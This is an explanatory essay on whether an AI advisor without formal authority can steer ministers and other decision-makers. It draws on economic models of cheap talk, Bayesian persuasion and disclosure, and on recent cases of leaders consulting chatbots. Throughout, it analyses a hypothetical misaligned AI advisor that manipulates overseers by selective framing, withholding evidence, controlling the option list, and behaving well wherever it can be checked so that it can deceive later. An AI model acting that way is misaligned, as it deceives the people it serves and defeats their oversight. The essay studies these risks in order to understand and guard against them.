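# Whether advanced AI can steer human decision-makers without holding formal authority

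## What formal authority is, and the argument that it protects little

Many proposals for using advanced AI safely leave the final decision to a person. An AI system collects the facts, analyses them and recommends a course of action, and then a minister, a general or a company board decides. This arrangement is appealing because a system that can only advise cannot launch a weapon, spend money or arrest anyone, and a human can always reject its advice. Critics reply that whoever supplies the information for a decision can often determine its outcome, so a person may keep every official power and still choose what the advisor favoured.

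The dispute depends on the difference between two kinds of authority. *Formal authority* is the recognised right to make a decision, such as the power to sign, order or veto. *Real authority* is effective control over what gets decided, whoever holds the formal right. The *decision-maker* is the person or body with formal authority over the decision. An *AI advisor* is an AI system that supplies information, analysis or recommendations but cannot itself put the decision into effect.

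The usual label for such arrangements, "human in the loop", does not distinguish being informed from being in control. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humanwashing* that keeping a colleague in the loop means passing on information, normally without expecting the colleague to act. An engineer's control loop, by contrast, changes what the machine does. A minister who reads every briefing is in an information loop but may not be in a control loop.

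### One decision, stage by stage

Suppose a health minister must decide whether to approve a national screening programme. The decision passes through six stages, and she has to be present for only one.

| Stage | What happens | Who can hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Trial results, cost figures and hospitals' views come in | AI advisor |
| Analysis | The figures become a forecast of lives saved and money spent | AI advisor |
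| Drawing up options | Dozens of conceivable schemes shrink to three | AI advisor |
| Recommendation | A paper names the preferred scheme | AI advisor |
| Sign-off | The minister approves, refuses or asks for more work | Minister |
| Execution | Agencies hire staff, buy scanners and invite patients | Officials and contractors |

Nothing in the table breaches the rule that a human decides. Yet by the time the paper reaches the minister, the choice of trials, the cost assumptions and the shortlist are already set. If she asks for more work, her request goes to the same AI advisor.

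*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines the control she stands to lose as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires a working loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention, and distorted sensing can break the loop while the rest of it runs normally. The paper also argues that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, an advisor full of random errors might wreck the screening programme without pushing it in any particular direction, and nobody would then have real authority over it. The case against relying on formal authority mostly concerns errors that push decisions in a particular direction.

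### Aghion and Tirole's model

The economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) defines formal authority as "the right to decide" and real authority as "the effective control over decisions". Its examples include company boards, which top executives may dominate, and the president of a country, who has real authority over only a few of the executive branch's decisions.

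In the model, a principal (she) holds formal authority and an agent (he) works for her. They face at least three possible projects, which look identical until somebody investigates. Each project carries a profit for her and a separate private benefit for him, and some are bad enough that an uninformed person would rather do nothing than pick at random. The principal and the agent each investigate, and each learns either what every project is worth or nothing at all. The principal succeeds with probability E and the agent with probability e. He then reports to her, and she chooses.

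With probability E, the principal is informed and picks her own favourite option, whatever the agent proposes. With probability (1 − E)e, she is uninformed and he is informed, so he proposes his favourite and she approves it. If neither is informed, nothing happens. If E is 0.2 and e is 0.9, which roughly describes a busy minister and a very capable advisor, the agent's choice prevails with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, even though the principal could overrule him every time. She makes her own choice in 20% of cases, and the remaining 8% end in inaction.

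That 0.72 measures influence and says nothing yet about harm. Harm depends on how far the two agree, which Aghion and Tirole capture with a congruence parameter, α: if her favourite project would bring her a profit of B, his favourite brings her αB on average. Before she subtracts the cost of her own investigation, her expected profit is

EB + (1 − E)eαB.

With the same E and e, she can expect about 0.85B when α is 0.9 and 0.56B when α is 0.5. Both are more than the 0.2B she would get by approving only what she had worked out for herself, so a principal with a like-minded expert does well to approve what he recommends.

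In the model, the benefit to her of a little more checking is proportional to (1 − αe)B, because checking helps only when the agent might be ignorant or might want something else. If α stays at 0.9 and e rises from 0.5 to 0.9, that benefit falls from 0.55B to 0.19B. So she has good reason to investigate less when her advisor improves, even if she trusts it no more than before. Overload and urgency have the same effect. Aghion and Tirole mention the outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only once it is finished.

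Gans (2025) reaches a related result for AI in *AI as Strategist*. In his model of a company, formal control becomes less valuable to a strategist as the strategist's credibility rises, so an AI needs formal authority least in the data-rich fields where its analysis is best. He presents the paper as a thought experiment about future systems, and it contains no measurements. Still, it suggests that withholding formal power from a very capable system may limit its influence less than people expect.

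### Why the principal approves, and when she should not

Aghion and Tirole assume that the agent's interests partly match the principal's. They set α above zero, so his favourite project does her some good on average, while refusing it yields nothing. An uninformed principal therefore approves it. They write that a principal will not overrule a much better informed subordinate if their objectives are not too opposed. The assumption is often reasonable for an employee, because the principal recruited him, trained him and has some say over his career, all of which Aghion and Tirole list as ways to raise congruence.

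The assumption that α is positive is doubtful for a misaligned AI advisor, one whose learned aims differ from those its developers and users intend. Suppose α is −0.5, so that the advisor's favourite option loses the minister, on average, half of what her own favourite would have gained her. Signing everything she cannot check then yields 0.2B − 0.36B, a loss of 0.16B, whereas refusing everything she cannot check still yields 0.2B. A minister who knew this would refuse. The principal in the model does know α, but a real one has to estimate it from the advisor's conduct on matters that somebody could verify. If the advisor behaves well on those and badly elsewhere, her estimate will be too high and she will go on signing.

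Aghion and Tirole note in a footnote that a veto can still protect the principal. In their model, formal authority is useless to an uninformed principal only because she prefers any project she is likely to be offered to no project. If one of the possible projects would hurt her, she can refuse to approve a proposal until the agent shows that it isn't the harmful one. This works if the information is "hard", meaning that she can verify it without effort or expense once she has it, whereas with "soft" information she has only his word.

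Their treatment of communication is less comforting. An agent who could make the principal's investigation easier will do so only if the share of his private benefit he expects to keep when she chooses is greater than e, his own chance of being informed. If e is 0.9, he must expect to keep more than nine tenths of that benefit. So in this model, a more capable subordinate must be in closer agreement with the principal before he gains from being open. Whether an AI system has anything like a private benefit is a separate question, about why it might favor one decision over another at all.

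### Officials, oracles and tools

Aghion and Tirole took their approach from the German sociologist Max Weber, whose widow published his account of bureaucracy in 1921/22 (Sager and Rosser 2021, *Weberian Bureaucracy*). Weber wrote in *Bureaucracy* that the political master always stands before the trained official as "a dilettante facing the expert". He thought this was true whether the master was a parliament, an elected president, a hereditary monarch or a people voting by referendum. He added that officials widen the gap by keeping their knowledge secret, and that they prefer a poorly informed parliament. In one respect, he thought, an absolute monarch is worse off than a constitutional king, because the monarch gets information only from the bureaucracy, while the king can also judge the experts by public criticism.

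Part of Weber's case does not carry over to AI advisors. In his best-known example, Frederick the Great's decrees abolishing serfdom came to nothing because officials ignored them. Those officials had power over execution, which an AI advisor by definition lacks. Weber also denied that being indispensable makes a group powerful, since slaves were indispensable to some economies without ruling them. As a remedy for experts' power, he described how rulers gathered experts into standing councils and kept "one expert in check by others". He would not say how well this worked in general, and he observed that such councils gave way once administration needed quick decisions.

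AI researchers have had a similar debate. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined "oracle AI", a system that acts in the world only by answering questions. They found that even this narrow design presents considerable challenges, because a superintelligent system with flawed goals would have so much power to direct the future.

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought the literature on oracles had missed a safer design. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the passage describing it, from his critique of the Singularity Institute, a group working on the dangers of advanced AI. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driver to take it or change the settings. A "tool" of this kind calculates which action would score best on some measure and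 summarises the calculation for a human, including the likely consequences and the alternatives, whereas an "agent" makes the same calculation and carries out the action. Karnofsky took the literature's oracle to be a confined agent with its own goals. He thought a tool, having no goals, might misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect it to display its results deceptively.

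Critics doubted that the distinction would hold. Karnofsky quotes an earlier essay in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, argued that a powerful question-answerer "needs goals in order to decide how to think", though Karnofsky found the passage vague. Yudkowsky's direct answer, *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), classed tools among "non-self-modifying planning Oracles", which grouped them with the designs Karnofsky had wanted to avoid.

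Another worry is that the human who approves a plan may not be shown its consequences. *Tools versus agents*, another response, imagines a system that answers a request to prevent human suffering with two plans, one to kill everybody and one to cure all disease. A human veto works perfectly in that case. A commenter on Karnofsky's objection sketched a worse one in mock code, in which the program reports its leading action for "peace on earth", the user presses Enter, and two years later only the crickets are left. The user approved the action, but the display had not shown that outcome.

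Karnofsky's confidence depended on programmers being able to separate how software scores options from how it presents them, as they could in 2012. He allowed that some routes to advanced AI might rule this out, and large language models look like one of them. Training shapes how these models rank options and how they describe them together, and developers do not write separate code for each.

### The argument, and what tells against it

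Put as premises, the case against relying on formal authority runs as follows.

1. An AI advisor supplies most of the inputs to an important decision: the evidence, the analysis, the options and the recommendation.
2. Those inputs largely settle what the decision-maker chooses.
3. The advisor has a harmful lean, a tendency to favour an option that damages the decision-maker or the people she answers for.
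4. The decision-maker cannot detect the lean in time to refuse.

If all four hold, her formal authority will not prevent the harmful choice.

Under premises 1 and 2, the advisor has real authority. That alone is no cause for alarm, since the principal with the like-minded expert was better off for signing. Premise 3 introduces the harm. Premise 4 probably matters most, because the minister's veto still works against a lean she can see. The words "in time" also matter, because she can cancel a screening programme a year later but can't recall a missile. Premise 4 becomes more likely the more fully premise 1 holds, since an advisor that selects the evidence also selects much of what might have revealed its lean.

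Defenders of the human veto mostly attack premises 2 and 4. Politicians often disregard expert advice. They hear from rival departments, lobbyists, newspapers and their own parties, they have convictions of their own, and they can say no without giving a reason. Any advisor also has limited influence over a person who reasons correctly and knows what the advisor wants, and a refusal can be valuable where doing nothing is safe. On this view, the example of the minister with E at 0.2 is exaggerated, at least for the decisions she cares about.

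### Leaders who already consult AI

A dispute in South Korea in October 2026 gives some support to both sides. President Lee Jae Myung wanted the heads of two new investigative and prosecution agencies to attend Cabinet meetings. *President uses Gemini to defend plans to invite prosecution chiefs* (Son, 2026) describes this as contrary to a decades-long convention. On 21 October Lee defended the plan in an X post titled "I asked Gemini", referring to Google's AI assistant. According to the answer he shared, keeping the chiefs out would contradict the Government Organization Act, which places both agencies under the president's authority.

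Opposition politicians from the People Power Party then asked Gemini themselves. *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (Yi, 2026) reports that Kim Jae-won received a warning that attendance could make independence appear compromised, and that Yoon Sang-hyun told a parliamentary audit that Gemini's answer had been that regular attendance was inappropriate. Na Kyung-won, also of the party, accused the president of getting "a biased answer through a biased question". Lee's office replied that he had only checked facts about the law. According to *靑 "대통령, AI에 국정 기대는 것 아냐"* (박 [Park], 2026), it added that the president was already convinced of the reasoning and had voiced it at a Cabinet meeting on 13 October.

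If that account is right, the president had already made up his mind and went to the chatbot for support, so its advice changed nothing and premise 2 fails in this case. The conflicting answers are also evidence against the idea that one AI system would push every leader the same way, since any lean in them seems to have come largely from the questions. But this case is easy for the defenders, because the statute was public, the president's opponents had the same chatbot, and he published what it told him. A confidential briefing on an unfamiliar subject would have none of those checks.

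Other leaders disclose less. Han (2026), in *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*, reports that when journalists asked President Donald Trump how he uses AI, he replied, "Well, I don't want to tell you that." Senator Tommy Tuberville has said that he uses ChatGPT on long drives to learn about subjects like Medicare and Medicaid, the US public health insurance programmes. His use comes closer to premise 1 than anything in the Korean affair, because a person still learning the basics of a subject has little knowledge to check the answers against. Han also describes a case in which text generated by Anthropic's Claude accidentally ended up in the summary accompanying an amendment to a defence bill.

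During the Korean dispute, a journalist asked the AI researcher Joanna Bryson how anyone could tell whether a president with an AI assistant was still in control or was merely endorsing a machine's conclusion. Bryson (2026), in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, answered that there is no simple way to monitor this, and that the more powerful people are, the more it matters that a network around them holds them to account. She also recommended checking the sources a chatbot names, because it may not have drawn its answer from them. For hard questions, she consults several independent models, preferably from different countries. This resembles how Weber's rulers used their councils, and it depends on the models not sharing the same bias. It also takes staff and time, as Bryson acknowledges, and an overloaded minister has little of either.

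## How far advice can move a decision-maker who reasons correctly

Since the early 1980s, economists have studied situations like the minister's, in which one party has information, another has to act, and the two want different things. Their standard models assume that the decision-maker knows what the advisor wants and how it chooses its words, and that she draws exactly the right conclusion from whatever it tells her. No minister is like this, but the models show how much influence an advisor could have over someone who makes no mistakes. Any further influence has to come from mistakes, or from a decision-maker who can no longer manage without the advisor.

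In these models, a decision-maker reasons correctly if she uses Bayes' rule to get from her *prior* probability (how likely she thinks something is before she hears the advice) to her *posterior* probability (how likely she thinks it is afterwards). Suppose 10 of every 100 proposed screening programmes are worth funding, and the advisor recommends 9 of the 10 good ones along with 9 of the 90 bad ones. Half of the 18 recommended programmes are good, so a recommendation should raise her confidence that a programme is worth funding from 0.1 to 0.5. Silence should lower it to 1 in 82, or about 0.012. If she weights these two posteriors by how often each occurs, they average back to 0.1. The posteriors average back to the prior for advice from any source, as long as she understands how the advisor produces it, so she can't expect beforehand that the advice will raise her confidence on average.

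### Cheap talk

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models advice that the advisor can give without effort or penalty and the decision-maker cannot check, which economists call *cheap talk*. In the textbook version, the right decision is a number between 0 and 1, such as the share of a budget that a project deserves, and every value is equally likely at the start. Only the advisor knows the number. The decision-maker wants to choose exactly that number, while the advisor wants her to choose the number plus a fixed bias, b, which she knows. Each one's loss is the square of the distance between her decision and their own ideal.

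Complete honesty can't last here. If she believed every report, the advisor would add b to the true number, and she would then have reason to stop believing it. A game theory lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare derives what can survive instead. Let the advisor say only whether the number is below or above some threshold T. If she hears "below", her best choice is the midpoint of that range, T/2, and if she hears "above", it is (1 + T)/2. The advisor will report truthfully on both sides of the threshold only if it is indifferent between these two decisions when the number is exactly T. That requires its ideal, T + b, to lie halfway between them, which gives

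T = 1/2 − 2b.

At a bias of 0.1 the threshold is 0.3. The advisor can credibly say only "below 0.3" or "above 0.3", and the decision-maker responds by choosing 0.15 or 0.65. The lower range is narrower because the advisor always wants a higher number. The upper range must be wide enough that, when the true number is just under the threshold, saying "above" would lead her to choose a higher number than even the advisor wants. Otherwise the advisor would say "above" too often. The threshold reaches zero at a bias of 0.25, and at that bias or any larger one, nothing the advisor says can be informative.

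A smaller bias allows more ranges, each 4b longer than the one below it. A bias of 0.04 allows up to four ranges and a bias of 0.01 up to seven. Crawford and Sobel proved that equilibrium communication takes this form under much more general assumptions. They also proved that the decision-maker does better as the two sides' preferences get closer, provided the two sides settle on the most informative equilibrium available.

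The advisor's bias does not raise her decisions on average. When b is 0.1, she chooses 0.15 in 30% of cases and 0.65 in 70%, for an average of 0.5, the same as she would have chosen with no advice. The bias harms her by limiting what she can learn from the advisor. Her average squared error is about 0.031, compared with 0.083 with no advice and zero if she could have learned the number itself. The advisor is also worse off, with an average loss of 0.041 instead of the 0.01 it would have had if it could have told the truth and been believed.

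People in laboratory experiments roughly follow this pattern. Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, found that senders conveyed less information as the two sides' preferences diverged, and that average payoffs were close to those predicted. But senders consistently revealed more than the theory predicts.

Language models' messages reveal even more. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, gave eight models the true number, the bias and the payoff rule, and collected nearly 40,000 messages. In the standard versions of the task, the usual message was the true number plus the bias, and it made almost no difference whether the prompt stressed honesty or payoffs. A decision-maker who knows the bias can subtract it to recover the true number. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, observes that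 lies need not be deceptive, and these messages are an example because they would not deceive her. They would deceive someone who took them at face value, whose decision would then be too high by the full amount of the bias.

This is not proof of good character. The simulated receiver in this experiment had already learned how to decode each model's messages, so vagueness would only have lowered the models' payoff. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show how the models would behave where vagueness would raise their payoff. Four of the eight were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. These models often stated the correct ranges when the prompt told them how many the theory allows, but they did not do so unprompted.

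### Bayesian persuasion

An advisor has more power if it decides what gets investigated, even when it must report every result truthfully. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor and a judge. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. The judge wants just verdicts and convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants convictions regardless of guilt. The law obliges him to report the full outcome of his investigation, but he chooses whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the experts. The judge knows all of this.

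With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because guilt is less likely than innocence. A perfect investigation would produce 30 convictions. The prosecutor can double that with an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half of the 60 incriminated defendants are guilty, so an incriminating result leaves the judge exactly 50% sure of guilt, and she convicts. She convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

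He cannot go further. If the investigation also incriminated a 31st innocent defendant, an incriminating result would leave her less than 50% sure and she would acquit them all. The same reasoning gives a ceiling for any action. Let p be the prior probability that the action is right, and let c be the confidence she requires before taking it. If she takes it in a fraction q of cases, it must be right in at least qc of all cases. It can't be right in more than p of them, so

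q ≤ p / c.

| Prior probability that the action is right | Confidence she requires | Most often that advice can make her act |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 33% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 11% |
| 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.11% |

The bottom row could describe a drastic order, such as a retaliatory strike, that is right once in a thousand alarms. Perfect advice would lead the decision-maker to give the order in 0.1% of alarms. The most manipulative advice would raise that to about 0.11%, and she would give the order wrongly about once in 9,000 alarms. An advisor trying to bring about such a rare and extreme act would therefore have very little influence.

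Kamenica and Gentzkow's sender has the unusual advantage of committing to an investigation before he knows what it will find, and he cannot hide the result. They argue that some real arrangements come close to this, such as drug trials whose designs must be registered in advance. If the prosecutor could instead say whatever he liked (cheap talk), he would call every defendant guilty and the judge would ignore him. An advisor that can withhold evidence but cannot fake it falls in between. Hasani Balyani and colleagues think cheap talk describes language models better, because a model writes its advice after seeing the facts and cannot commit to a policy beforehand. Still, *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) identifies conditions under which a sender gets the full persuasion payoff with no power to commit. Whether an AI can commit matters less for setting an upper limit on its influence,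 because Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that no other way of communicating would gain the sender more.

The ceiling depends heavily on the prior, which changes with circumstances. A strike may be the right response to one in a thousand alarms in ordinary times but three in ten during a war, which would raise the ceiling from 0.11% to 33%.

The ceiling also protects against only one kind of error. Suppose the drastic order is to evacuate a city, and the advisor wants the decision-maker never to give it, even when the danger is real. Staying put is right 99.9% of the time, and she needs only slightly more than 10% confidence that it is right to choose it. Since p/c is far above 1, there is no ceiling on how often the advisor can get her to stay put. It only has to keep quiet when the danger is real.

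### Why listening does no harm on average

The prosecutor's manipulation does not make the judge's verdicts less accurate. If she ignored him and acquitted everyone, she would be right about the 70 innocent defendants. With his investigation, she correctly acquits 40 innocent defendants and convicts 30 guilty ones, which is also 70 correct verdicts.

More generally, a decision-maker who interprets messages correctly does at least as well with advice as without it, on average across the messages she might receive. Whatever the message, she can still take the action she would have taken without advice, and she switches only if, given the message, another action has a higher expected payoff. In the cheap-talk example she does much better with advice, even though the advisor is biased and she can't check anything it tells her.

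However, the gain from advice can be zero. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) models a misaligned AI that knows the answers to a list of yes-or-no questions. The human wants to answer as many as possible correctly, and the AI wants her to answer "yes" as often as possible. If the questions are unrelated, the AI's best strategy leaves her exactly as accurate as she would be alone. If they are related, she can gain something, but never more than half of what she was missing. Someone who would have got six of ten questions right alone can expect at most eight. The largest improvement that Yachbes and Tardos construct is about 26%, compared with a proven upper limit of 50%. In this model, a correct reasoner is safe with a misaligned advisor, but the advice may not be worth paying for.

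The assurance that advice leaves a decision-maker no worse off on average also covers only her own payoffs. The judge's payoffs count a wrongful conviction and a wrongful acquittal as equally bad, so by that measure the prosecutor's investigation does no harm, even though it sends 30 innocent people to prison who would have gone free without it. Advice can similarly leave a minister no worse off by her own standards while harming the people she answers for.

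The comparison is also with the same person ignoring the same advice. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal investigates less as her agent gets better. If the minister has cut back her own analysts because the AI advisor seemed so capable, ignoring it leaves her worse informed than she was before it arrived. Listening to it is still better than ignoring it, but only because she now has so little other information.

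### What happens when she is wrong about the advisor

These limits all assume that the decision-maker knows what the advisor wants and how it turns facts into advice. In the MIT lecture's model, the decision-maker knows the advisor's bias, though the lecturer said a richer model could drop this assumption. The assumption is hard to defend for an AI system whose training may have given it aims that nobody intended.

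If a decision-maker doesn't realise that the advisor may slant its advice, there can be no limit to how far it moves her. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models a person who updates by Bayes' rule but takes the advisor's figure to be an honest, slightly noisy measurement. Suppose the minister thinks a programme will save 10 lives a year, she gives the advisor's estimate the same weight as her own, and the advisor wants her to settle on 40. It reports 70, and she averages the two figures to get 40. She has calculated correctly, yet the advisor can move her estimate to any figure it chooses. In the model, it misses its target only if she might also consult another AI system and it can't tell whether she will.

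Few people trust an advisor unconditionally, so it is worth asking how much trust is enough to cause trouble. Suppose an action is right 10% of the time. An honest advisor recommends it only when it is right, and a compromised one recommends it every time. Let t be the probability she assigns to the advisor being honest. A recommendation reaches her whenever the action is right, from either type, and also whenever the action is wrong and the advisor is compromised. Her confidence after hearing a recommendation should therefore be

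0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9(1 − t)).

This comes to about 0.92 if t is 0.99, 0.53 if t is 0.9, and 0.18 if t is 0.5. A decision-maker who requires 90% confidence will act on the recommendation only in the first case. The cut-off is a t of about 0.988, so the seemingly small error of overestimating t as 0.99 when it is 0.9 turns a refusal into approval.

If the advisor is in fact compromised, the decision-maker approves every time and is wrong in 90% of cases, about eight times the 11% ceiling the table gives for this action.

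The decision-maker may not have made a mistake. Suppose that 99 advisors in 100 are honest, so that a t of 0.99 is exactly right. Across all of them she acts in about 10.9% of cases, just under the ceiling, and she is right to listen. But that average includes the 99 honest advisors, so it doesn't protect a minister who has the dishonest one. If thousands of offices run copies of the same model and that model is dishonest, they will all have a dishonest advisor at the same time.

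A decision-maker needs far more trust in her advisor to take an action that is rarely right. For the order that is right once in a thousand alarms, a recommendation raises her confidence to only 0.09 if t is 0.99. To reach 0.9, she would have to believe that fewer than about one advisor in 9,000 is compromised. A careful person would refuse without that belief, which is some comfort. But showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one case in 9,000 goes wrong would require checking about 27,000 cases and finding no failures, and decisions about war or shutting down a power grid are too rare for that.

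According to *Changing Simplistic Worldviews* (2024), a receiver who overestimates how often her interests match the sender's is easier to persuade and worse off as a result, while one who underestimates this can gain at the sender's expense. Suspicion therefore has some value against a biased advisor, but it does harm when the advisor is honest. At a t of 0.5, the decision-maker above would reject advice that was always correct.

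A *known* risk of tampering can work against the manipulator. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) studies a sender who commissions a report and has some chance of influencing what it says. It shows that a higher chance can help the receiver and make the sender's payoff drop abruptly. In the trial example, if the prosecutor has a small chance of secretly replacing the result with an incriminating one, he can compensate by ordering a more accurate investigation and still get convictions in 60% of cases. Once the chance passes 3/7, even a perfect investigation would leave the judge less than 50% sure of guilt after an incriminating result, and convictions fall to zero. The judge is protected because she knows the true chance of tampering. If she thought it was negligible, the prosecutor could tamper every time.

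### Whether experience can correct the error

An advisor that recommends the action every time quickly arouses suspicion. An honest advisor would recommend it in only 10% of cases, so each recommendation is evidence of tampering. A decision-maker who starts with t, the probability that the advisor is honest, at 0.99 should lower it to 0.91 after one recommendation and to about 0.5 after two in a row, before she has seen how either turned out. By the second recommendation, her confidence in the action has fallen to 0.55, so she refuses.

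A more patient advisor leaves no such evidence. If it acts as the honest type would whenever the decision-maker can check, its record is identical to an honest advisor's, and no amount of good service should change her estimate of t. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) analysed this problem long before it concerned AI. An advisor whose motives are uncertain benefits from building a reputation through accurate and useful advice, and in some circumstances it then benefits from using that reputation to deceive. The simple calculation with t applies to the occasion when it deceives her.

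Checking the advice against known facts may not help either. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) considers a treatment that 40% of patients need. Treating a patient who needs it is worth +1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and withholding treatment is worth zero. An AI reports how the need for treatment relates to a new characteristic that divides patients into groups of 40% and 60%. In fact, everyone in the smaller group needs treatment and nobody in the larger group does. A misaligned AI reports that nobody in the smaller group needs it and two thirds of the larger group do, which is also consistent with the known overall rate of 40%.

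The false report matches what the hospital already knew, since two thirds of 60% is 40%. The hospital treats the entire larger group and averages −0.6 per patient, compared with +0.4 under honest advice and zero if it treated nobody. The false report changes who gets treated, but the hospital still treats only 60% of patients, which is below the ceiling of p/c = 0.4/0.5, or 80%, on how often it acts.

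Fudenberg and Liang propose limiting how many cases the AI can affect. Suppose only 25% of patients need treatment, and the AI may use just one characteristic, which singles out 1% of patients. The AI can then cause the wrong treatment of at most that 1%. It cannot claim that most of the other 99% need treatment, because the hospital's records would contradict it. The same limit means that an honest AI can help only 1% of patients.

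### What this does to the four premises

According to premises 1 and 3 of the argument against formal authority, the advisor supplies most of the decision-maker's inputs and has a harmful bias. Even if both premises are true, a decision-maker who reasons perfectly will do no worse on average than if she had ignored the advisor.

Premise 2 says that the inputs a decision-maker receives largely settle what she chooses. For drastic actions, this premise depends on human weakness. If such an action is rarely right and she demands high confidence before taking it, an advisor can get her to take it often only if she draws the wrong conclusions from what she hears or trusts the advisor more than it deserves. She may also go along with an advisor she is suspicious of if she can't function without it.

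Premise 4 needs rewording, because a decision-maker who reasons correctly can guard against biased advice without detecting the bias. She only needs to know how likely an advisor of this kind is to be biased, and to adjust how much evidence she demands before following its advice. The premise should therefore be that she trusts the advisor too much. This may not be her fault, since if a misaligned system behaves well wherever anyone can check, she has no evidence that would lead her to a better estimate.

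Some harm can occur even when the decision-maker makes no mistake. Her advisor can stay silent when she ought to act, or harm other people while leaving her no worse off. Even if she trusts advisors exactly as much as she should, she can still happen to get a bad one.

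## Choosing the evidence and settling the analysis

Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor had to report everything his investigation found, but an AI advisor that briefs a minister has more freedom. It may have to cut thousands of pages of evidence to five, then turn what remains into a forecast she can use. It can favour one option at either step without writing anything false. *Selective framing* means influencing a choice through what a briefing includes, leaves out, puts first or offers as an option, while keeping every statement true.

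### A briefing with no false statements

Suppose the AI advisor on the screening programme has these facts on file. Over ten years, 5 of every 1,000 unscreened people die of the disease, compared with 4 of every 1,000 who attend screening. Of those 1,000 attenders, 200 get at least one false alarm, and 5 are treated for a disease that would never have harmed them. A smaller scheme, open only to people with a family history, would prevent 60% as many deaths for a fifth of the cost. Two advisors could each brief the minister truthfully from these files and leave her with opposite impressions.

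| In the files | Briefing in favour | Briefing against |
|---|---|---|
| 5 deaths per 1,000 without screening, 4 with it | Screening cuts deaths from the disease by 20% | Screening prevents one death per 1,000 people in ten years |
| 200 false alarms and 5 needless treatments per 1,000 | In an annex, or nowhere | On the first page: 200 false alarms for every death prevented |
| A family-history scheme with 60% of the benefit for a fifth of the cost | Missing from the list of options | Offered as the sensible alternative |

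A minister who knew the starting rate could convert either description of the deaths into the other. But "20%" on its own could describe a fall from 5 deaths to 4 in every 1,000 people or in every 100,000. The wording misleads her only because the briefing in favour also omits the starting rate.

The order in which people see evidence affects their conclusions, even though the same facts support the same conclusion in any order. People tend to stay close to the first figure they see. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The agents averaged seven to nine years of experience, yet the listed prices influenced their valuations as strongly as those of undergraduates. The students admitted being influenced, while the agents largely denied it and said they had relied on the property's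 features, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement.

The list of options gives an advisor the most control. Suppose there are 30 possible screening schemes. The minister could rank them all if she saw them, but she sees only the three on the paper and always picks her favourite of those. An advisor that knows her ranking can get her to choose any scheme except the two she likes least, by listing it with two she likes less. Her right to refuse protects her from any scheme she thinks is worse than having no programme. But if she considers nine of the schemes better than nothing, the advisor still determines which of those nine she gets. She could ask for a scheme that isn't on the list, but only if it occurs to her that one exists.

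### Why silence should count as bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that leaving things out should not work on a sufficiently sceptical reader. Suppose an advisor has a trial result showing how many lives a programme would save each year, with every number from 0 to 100 equally likely. The advisor wants the minister's estimate to be as high as possible, and it can withhold the result but cannot fake it. If the minister took silence to mean an average programme, worth 50 lives, any advisor with a result above 50 would disclose it. Silence would then come only from results below 50, which average 25. The minister would lower her estimate to 25, so any advisor with a result above 25 would disclose it too, and she would lower her estimate again to 12.5. The reasoning continues until she takes silence to mean zero, so the advisor gains nothing by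 withholding even a poor result. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

The argument requires that disclosure costs the advisor nothing and that the minister knows the advisor has a result. If it might have none, she cannot tell a bad result from a missing one. Let p be the probability that the advisor has a result, and let x be her estimate when it says nothing. An advisor with a result will withhold anything below x. Silence therefore comes either from an advisor with no result, where the average is 50, or from one that is hiding a result between 0 and x, where the average is x/2. Weighting the two cases by how often they occur gives

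x = [50(1 − p) + p(x/100)(x/2)] / [(1 − p) + p(x/100)].

If p is 0.5, x is about 41, so an advisor that knows the programme would save only 5 lives can leave her with an estimate of 41 by keeping quiet. If p is 0.9, her estimate after silence falls to 24, and even at 0.99 it is still 9. She has made no mistake in any of these cases, because her estimate is right on average across all the silences she might meet, but she can't tell which kind of silence she has met.

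The problem is worse with many pieces of evidence. Suppose 80% of studies of a programme that works are favourable, 50% of studies of a useless one are favourable, and the minister initially thinks her programme is equally likely to be either. The advisor shows her five favourable studies. If no other studies exist, she should now be 91% sure that the programme works. If the advisor picked them from 20, she has learned almost nothing, since 20 studies of a useless programme would include at least five favourable ones more than 99% of the time. The five studies look the same in both cases, so she needs to know how many others the advisor read. That number is hard to guess when the advisor is an AI system that can search an entire literature in minutes.

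Silence can also have innocent reasons. A five-page briefing omits nearly everything for lack of space, and a minister who treated each omission as bad news would never approve anything. *Silence is Safest* (Bond and Zeng, 2018) adds that people may keep quiet because they are unsure what their audience would prefer to hear. It also cites research in which restaurants with the very best hygiene ratings did not disclose them, while those rated slightly lower did so to stand out from the rest.

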